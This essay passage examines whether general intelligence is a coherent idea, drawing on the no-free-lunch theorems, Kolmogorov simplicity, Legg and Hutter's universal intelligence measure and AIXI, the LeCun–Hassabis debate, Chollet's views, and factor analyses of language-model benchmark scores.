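A small example shows why the theorem about learning is true. An unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the outputs for A and B and has to predict the output for C.

One learner, the copier, predicts that C will have the same output as B. A second, the switcher, predicts the opposite of B's output, and a third always predicts 0.

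| Outputs for A, B, C | Copier | Switcher | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

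The tie is unavoidable because the rules come in pairs that agree on A and B and differ only on C. A learner that has seen 0 and 0 may be facing the rule 0, 0, 0 or the rule 0, 0, 1, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four such pairs, so every learner is right for four of the eight rules. A learner must choose a prediction for each of the four combinations of values it might see, so there are 16 possible learners, and a superintelligence would have to be one of them.

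Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a similar example in which someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. The methods therefore have the same spread of results as well as the same average, so none is less risky than the others.

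Wolpert applies the theorem to science itself. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, across all possible problems, a scientist who keeps the method that predicts it worst does better than the normal scientist as often as the reverse. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, so the theorem seems to imply that, across all possible problems, trusting theories that fail their tests works as well as trusting theories that pass them.

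### The assumption that does the work

Nobody runs a laboratory this way, because the theorem counts all eight rules as equally likely. That is equivalent to choosing each output with a separate flip of a fair coin, so the outputs for A and B carry no information about the output for C. With a million inputs instead of three, a learner that had seen 999,999 zeros would still have an even chance of seeing a one next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say one can regard the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

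Unequal probabilities do not always break the tie. If 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 were equally likely, and the other six rules were less likely but equal to one another, every learner would still be right half the time. The tie breaks when one of two rules that agree on A and B is more likely than the other. Suppose that the two constant rules, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The copier still succeeds on only four of the eight rules, but these include the two most likely ones, so it is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3. The learner that always says 0 is right half the time, and the switcher is right a third of the time.

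In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search methods tie on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Very few sets have this property, and Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely in problems of practical interest. For a tie, a map of hills and valleys, for example, would have to be no more likely than the same heights scattered at random.

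Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems practitioners face are not all equally likely, and Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions. In his view, the more useful result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. He also warns that it isn't enough to say that the world has some structure, because an algorithm has to fit the particular structure that exists. If the extra probability in the small example went to 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, the switcher would be the one to succeed two times in three.

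Step 2 therefore depends on whether problems in different domains share a structure that one learner could fit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, and that the shared structure is simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such short program. At most one string in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself, so data drawn uniformly at random almost certainly contain no pattern to learn.

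Goldblum and colleagues showed that real data have structure by compressing the labels of many ordinary datasets far below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They then tested whether neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domain they were designed for. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and gave the pictures to convolutional networks. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures they were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, and a preference for simple solutions explained nearly all of their success.

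The team also tested language models on sequences of numbers generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more than smaller ones did. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random settings, produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than chance would, so their preference for simplicity must come from the design of the network.

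The evidence is itself biased, because people collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. This weakens the argument only to a limited extent, since step 2 is about problems that somebody wants to solve. A more serious restriction is that a pattern can be simple to describe but hard to find. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure because they perform only limited computation on each input.

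Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for simplicity is another assumption about the world, and that it is "completely consistent" with his theorems. He is right, but scientists rely on the same assumption, and so does anyone who expects a kettle that worked today to work tomorrow. The theorems also give no reason to favour specialised systems over general learners. For both, success in some possible worlds is offset by failure in others, but a general learner's failures don't matter if they occur only in worlds without patterns. The theorems do refute the most literal form of the omnipotence claim, because no learner can succeed in every possible world.

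### A score over all environments

If simplicity is what the world's problems have in common, one can measure general intelligence by how well an agent does when simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do exactly this. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent always has the goal of collecting as much reward as it can, but since the environment decides what earns reward, the framework can represent anything from winning at chess to solving a puzzle. The score of an agent is

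Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
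- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.
- Υ is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

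Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. They based the weights on simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as a part of intelligence. An IQ test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

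The formula provides a way to add up ability in different domains, which Hanson complained nobody knew how to do, but its weights don't depend on how much each domain matters to anyone. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one, since that program can get a little reward in almost any environment. This ranking makes sense for a measure of generality, but much less for a measure of power. Legg and Hutter even wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

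### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. It has no special module for chess or language or anything else, and follows the same procedure in every environment:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). These weights are its prior.
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what just happened. A hypothesis that ruled it out drops to zero.
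3. It considers every possible plan, where a plan specifies what to do after anything that might happen next, and works out how much reward the plan would bring under each remaining hypothesis.
4. It averages these rewards, using the current weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the best average.
5. It sees what happens and goes back to step 2 of this procedure.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses the number of heads in a toss of two 50-cent coins and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. AIXI would soon find that guessing one head pays best if the coins are fair. If two heads kept coming up, it would give more weight to hypotheses in which the coins are biased and switch to guessing two. It would learn chess or chemistry in the same way.

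AIXI shows that a single procedure for pursuing any goal in any computable environment is a coherent idea, which is more than Pinker allowed in 2022. It doesn't show that anyone could build one. No program can work out K for every piece of data, because confirming that a description is the shortest requires knowing whether each shorter program ever finishes running, and no general method can determine that. Even if K were supplied, the planning would be infeasible. If an agent has ten possible actions at each turn and the environment has ten possible responses, the next 20 turns can go in 10⁴⁰ different ways. A real machine has to ignore nearly all of them, and knowing which ones to ignore depends on knowledge of the subject, so it may need the kind of gadgets Pinker describes.

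AIXI also depends on its prior, because the length of the shortest program for an environment, and therefore the environment's weight, varies with the programming language. This matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because a program of fixed length can translate between two languages, so changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes. Researchers hoped that something similar would hold for an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts the conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and explains that a bad choice of prior can prevent this.

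Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly AIXI can do with the wrong prior. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain routine leads to "hell", an environment that never gives any reward again. Suppose the routine is to stay in one room, where a modest reward arrives every day. AIXI stays because leaving seems too dangerous. Although its reasoning is flawless, it learns nothing about the world outside and never sees evidence against the hypothesis, which keeps its weight for as long as AIXI follows the routine.

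In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a prior of this kind can make AIXI follow a routine that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, when guessing by coin toss would get half right. Leike and Hutter titled the general result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The measure of intelligence has the same weakness, because for a suitable choice of programming language, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

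Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs justify, but the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Step 4 of the argument from intelligence to power holds that more intelligence brings more knowledge, but even with unlimited computing power, AIXI can fail to gain knowledge it could have had by trying something.

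The environment also limits what an agent can achieve, however much computing power it has and however good its prior is. When the two coins are fair, the best possible guess is right half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average. AIXI earns the same average as a child who always says "one". Legg and Hutter also imagine a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good as anything else. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure includes both hell and "heaven", which always gives the maximum reward. Every agent therefore scores above 0 and below a perfect 1.

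Even an intelligent agent may do worse than its environment permits. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Every yes earns the player the note and every no loses it, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes. But this time the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. The omnipotence claim thus fails even for the ideal agent. The decisive-advantage claim is about one particular environment, a planet with people on it, and how much a superintelligence could do there is a factual question that can't be answered from the formula.

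### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

AIXI is general in a way that no physical system could be, which raises the question of whether humans count as general. In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once.

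Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The latter term comes from Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. With enough data, he argued, such a system is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory". He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

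His distinction is a good one, but the appeal to Turing machines does little to support it. A cheap laptop with enough memory can also run any program, including a superhuman chess program or a perfect simulation of a physicist, but it won't discover either by itself. Being able to run every program doesn't mean being able to find the right one, and learning is mostly finding it. The 747 is better evidence, because nothing in the lives of early humans rewarded the ability to design jet engines, yet their descendants learned to do it with much the same brains.

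LeCun's chess example is also weaker than it sounds. Humans play chess badly compared with machines, but they built the machines. An agent that can make a tool for a task it is bad at has a much wider reach than its unaided performance suggests. And his denial of general intelligence implies no low ceiling for AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun repeated that human intelligence is "not general at all", and mentioned that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. In the same answer he said he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Someone who fears such machines would find little comfort in learning that they are not truly general. (LeCun's own reassurance is a separate one, that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anybody.)

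### Adaptability as the goal

LeCun and three colleagues set out his side of the argument in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They want AI researchers to give up artificial general intelligence as their goal. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also argue that humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

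People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task consists of giving the right yes-or-no answer to every possible combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are about a million combinations, so the number of different tasks of this kind has more than 300,000 digits, far more than any brain could learn. But nearly all of these tasks are patternless lists of answers, which Goldblum and colleagues showed that nothing can learn. Counting them all equally repeats the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. The gaps in human ability that matter are useful, structured tasks that people still can't do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. These tasks give machines room to surpass humans.

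Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems outperform general ones. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do those better. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, and expect that no AI that also folds laundry will predict protein structures as well as a specialist. They allow for an exception if the system specialises internally, for example by sending each problem to a different part of itself.

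This is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but it has two weaknesses as an objection to general intelligence. First, a learner doesn't have to divide its energy among all conceivable tasks in advance, since it can wait and use it on the tasks it meets. Second, learning one task often reduces the energy needed for others, which the paper accepts for tasks with a common structure. The exception is also large. Even if a system sends laundry to one module and proteins to another, and so is internally a collection of specialists, its users still have a single system that does both.

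Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence. They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

A system that met this definition could learn to beat humans at every human task and at others besides, so it would have superhuman general intelligence in the usual sense. The definition therefore leaves little of the other side's position in dispute. It excludes only tasks without "utility", and the paper leaves open what utility is. The paper argues well against calling such a system "general" and against expecting one uniform network to be the best way to build it. But it gives no reason to think the system is impossible, and it recommends the system as the goal of the whole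 field.

The paper also dismisses Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence as not feasible, because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. But their formula is a measure, and an agent can have a score on it without being strong in every environment. The better objection is that nobody can calculate the score.

### Chollet on skill and situation

Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to one that Chollet proposed in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from earlier ones. To test people and machines by this standard, Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and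 the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond what young children have, such as how to count and recognise objects.

Chollet's measure can rank learners differently than speed alone does. Suppose two people take the same Italian lessons and reach the same standard in six months, but one already spoke Spanish and the other spoke only Korean. Both learned at the same speed. By Chollet's definition, the Korean speaker showed more intelligence because the Spanish speaker had a head start. His definition seems the better account of what intelligence is, but speed may be the better guide to power. Someone competing with a machine that masters a new skill in an hour has the same problem whether the machine relied on strong reasoning or on extensive prior knowledge of the subject.

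Chollet regards human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. He took a stronger position two years earlier, in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, where he cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. He doubted that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would survive for more than a few days. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argued that the brain has "hardcoded conceptions of having a body with hands that can grab", and that human intelligence needs such preconceptions before it can take control of the body.

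The octopus example is probably correct. It shows that a human brain, like AIXI, relies on a prior, in this case one that suits a human body. But it doesn't follow that the prior is useful only for the tasks that shaped it. People have learned to fly aircraft and steer robots on Mars without evolving any preconceptions about wings or wheels.

A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* gave the standard answer to arguments from the no-free-lunch theorem. A superintelligent machine would be as helpless as anyone in a completely random universe, but the machines people worry about would only have to outperform humans in this one. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky similarly argued that some problems are more general than others relative to the orderly universe we live in. He also answered Chollet's charge about superpowers by calling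 it "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

Chollet's more durable argument was that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. In his summary of the essay, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He says that human intelligence is "largely externalized" in civilisation, and that the present bottleneck is the environment, not the brain. If so, a better brain by itself would achieve less than believers in an intelligence explosion expect, because it would still depend on the same libraries, laboratories and colleagues as everyone else. This is a fair objection to stories in which a lone machine starts with nothing and gains power just by thinking. It is less reassuring about a machine that learns from civilisation's written record,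 because its training data would include much of the intelligence that Chollet places outside the brain.

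## Language models: one system on many tasks

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. MuZero needed a separately trained copy for each game, but people use a single trained copy of a language model for translation, programming, tax questions and wedding speeches. This makes language models the best available test of step 2, the claim that one ability can serve many domains.

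### Pinker's forecasts and what happened

In the 2018 Popular Science version of his chapter, Pinker called each AI system "an idiot savant" that was skilled at one job and could rarely carry the skill over to another. That was a fair description at the time, when a program that captioned photographs could do nothing else. It no longer fits the leading systems, although they still fail at a few things that a child finds easy.

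Pinker also knew of no project to build AGI and thought such a project "commercially dubious". AI companies now publish target dates. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. A researcher's job includes reading, programming, statistics and deciding what to try next, so even a gadget built only for that job would have to do several kinds of task.

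In June 2022 Pinker wrote on Aaronson's blog that no one was using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate such writing. He thought this was because people use language to express intentions, whereas GPT-3 only continued a text. Its makers, he thought, had not thought deeply about how a program might represent intentions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. Its engineers had trained a text predictor on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This was enough for people to start letting it handle their email, even though the engineers had not solved the problem of representing intentions. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief written with ChatGPT's help, which cited court decisions that did not exist. Pinker had described GPT-3 accurately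 but was wrong about what had to be solved before people would use a language model this way. The invented cases support his suspicion that fluent text can come from a system with a poor grasp of the facts.

He was more accurate about self-driving cars. In 2018 he wrote that "we're still not ready to loose self-driving cars on city streets", and in July 2022 that cars that drive better than humans appeared to be years if not decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers, at least for a taxi service in one carefully mapped city. Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix since 2020.

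Waymo's own figures on injury crashes, reported by Fortune, cover more than 270 million driverless miles, but only in places where the company chose to operate. Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. So "years" was right for city streets, rather than "decades", but a car that can drive anywhere a person can is still some way off.

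The freeway incidents suggest a weakness of specialised machines. A driver who understands why the police have stopped the traffic does not look for a way round them, and that understanding has little to do with steering. Waymo's researchers have tried to get some of it from a general model. In *EMMA* (2024) they built an experimental driving system on Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it to plan the car's path, detect objects and map the road. It did better at all three tasks when it learned them together than separately. The system could process only a few camera frames at a time and did not use laser sensors, so it was not ready to replace the specialised one.

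### What *g* measures

Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity, yet he defends *g*, which looks like one. To see why he thinks this is consistent, it helps to know how psychologists calculate it. They give many people several tests and work out how closely each pair of tests goes together. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The numbers in this table are invented but have a realistic pattern:

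| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. This is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. To summarise the table with as few numbers per person as possible, psychologists first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

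No test has a special position in this table, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The variance of the weighted sum is (1/2)² times the sum of all sixteen numbers in the table, or 10/4 = 2.5. The first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent, of the differences between people. This component is approximately *g*. Many psychologists use a related method called factor analysis, which usually gives a similar answer. The next component adds the two verbal scores and subtracts the other two. It has a variance of 0.9, or 22.5 per cent of the total, and separates people who are better with words from people who are better with numbers and shapes. In real sets of tests, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

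Sarah Constantin took up the point in July 2022. By Aaronson's account, she argued that *g* accounts for much of the variation in people's performance on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. She asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that *g* measures something that would still make sense well beyond the highest human score, though not all the way to "godlike infinity".

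Pinker answered that *g* measures differences among humans, within the narrow range that humans occupy, and explains almost nothing about how thinking works. He compared it to an athlete's overall pentathlon score. Better swimmers are, on average, also better at fencing and shooting, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and imagining a "superathlete" with an enormous score is no way to develop new technology. He added that if superintelligence just meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask what GPT-3's IQ was.

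The pentathlon is a good analogy for explanation but a weaker one for forecasting. A month earlier, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, which is meaningful but doesn't explain how a car moves. Yet engineers did extrapolate horsepower. James Watt used it to compare steam engines with horses, and engineers have since built locomotives with several thousand horsepower without needing a theory of how horses work. But a locomotive still can't leave its rails, however much horsepower it has, so a very large value on one useful measure doesn't settle what a machine can do.

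A 1916 result also supports Pinker better than his own analogies do. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* can appear even if the mind has no general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 separate gadgets whose strengths are unrelated. Each test draws on 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of those gadgets' strengths. Any two tests will share about 25 gadgets, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. With four such tests, the first component captures (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 of the variance, or 62.5 per cent, the same as in the table above. We would therefore expect a strong common factor even if intelligence were a collection of gadgets, as long as each task used many of them.

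But this version of the gadget theory is a weak objection to step 2. If each task draws on half of the gadgets, improving the gadgets for one task improves performance on nearly all the others, and in practice the mind would behave as if it had one ability.

### One number for 179 models

Researchers have since done for AI models what psychologists did for people. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

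σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. To set the scale, the team fixed D at 0 and α at 1 for WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A computer then finds the other values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83 per cent on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives 93 per cent.

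A single capability number per model accounts for benchmark scores surprisingly well. It explained 81 per cent of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. It also predicted something outside the benchmarks, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation on about 60 per cent of the models with such data and checked it on the rest. The capability number explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

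The formula assumes that one number is enough, so none of this tested whether it is. Ho and colleagues say outright that the assumption is false, and the errors in the predictions show where. Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of programming problems and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which allowed for more than one component. Two were enough to explain most of the variance. The larger was close to Ho and colleagues' capability number. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because a high score meant strong programming with poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. It is like the component in the invented table that separates words from shapes.

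Earlier analyses disagreed about how many factors there are. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that their abilities are "not monolithic". It found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and the first three together for about 97 per cent.

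These studies disagree less than they seem to, because every team found that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, and the number of factors depends partly on which tests are included. Someone who used five programming benchmarks and one vision benchmark would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected programming ability. Ho and colleagues warn that their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the history of benchmarks and finds that they were meant to show how useful a system is in a practical application, not to measure general cognitive ability.

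All these percentages are well above the 40 to 50 percent that *g* reaches in humans, but the models range from feeble to excellent, and any collection with such a wide spread will show a strong common factor. If psychologists tested a group of people aged from three to thirty, the first component would also be very large, and it would mostly measure age. The higher percentages therefore don't show that machines have more general intelligence than people do.

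### Money, data and common causes

For AI models, the equivalent of age is computing power. Suppose a language model handled poetry and arithmetic with separate parts. Training a larger model on more text would improve both, so across many models the two scores would rise together and an analyst would find a strong general factor. Pinker's comparison with cars is similar. A car with a more powerful engine often has a better sound system because the buyer paid more for both, but the engine doesn't improve the sound.

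The data fit this explanation fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the general factor and a model's size. Many of the 1,232 models on that leaderboard were modified versions of the same few originals, so the sample contained fewer than 1,232 independent models.

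Shared training data also matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares how people and language models handle everyday reasoning, found that models from different developers tend to fail on the same individual questions, including in ways that look idiosyncratic. We would expect this if the models had learned from similar data, like students using the same textbook, but not if each company had reached general intelligence by its own route.

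A common factor therefore can't show that one mechanism lies behind the different skills. A better test is to train two models in the same way except for one ingredient. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), training some models on text alone and others on text and computer code. They then tested the models on programming and on tasks that involve no programming. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and on general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. It made the models about twelve times better at programming.

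Learning to program made the models somewhat better at unrelated reasoning, which would not happen if each skill had its own separate mechanism. But their programming improved far more, so most of what they learned did not transfer to other tasks.

Recent progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The paper found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test that developers had not been training for, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This suggests that a model's abilities do not all rise together, and that progress depends partly on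 which ones companies choose to train.

Constantin asked about extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues did extrapolate. The capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues to October 2028, models will be able to complete tasks that would take a person 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Pinker said nobody could usefully make this sort of forecast from *g*. The forecast is based on the trend rather than any understanding of the mechanism, so it would be wrong if the trend did not hold.

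Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because equal steps on a benchmark need not be equal steps in ability. For a task like making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would transform the world, and further gains would matter much less. Hanson made nearly the same complaint about Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation. Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can complete gives a unit that has meaning outside the test, but only for the kinds of task that people have timed, which so far are mostly software tasks. According to step 3, machines could have "far more" of the same ability. Present evidence lets us rank models quite reliably but gives us only a rough idea of how much "far more" is.

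### Coffee mugs and neon signs

The models are also more uneven than a single number can show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by a team at Google in November 2026, contains 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one question and three close variants.

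Humanity's First Exam measures reliability as well as ability. Its questions come in families, each with four versions of a question. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly, and given four tries, they got at least one correct answer in every family. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it gets all four versions right. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 passed fewer than one family in five. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, with 92.4 per cent.

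If a model gets each question right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are random, its chance of getting all 16 answers right in four tries at each of four versions is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 per cent. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families of questions and reflect specific weaknesses more than a general tendency to make errors.

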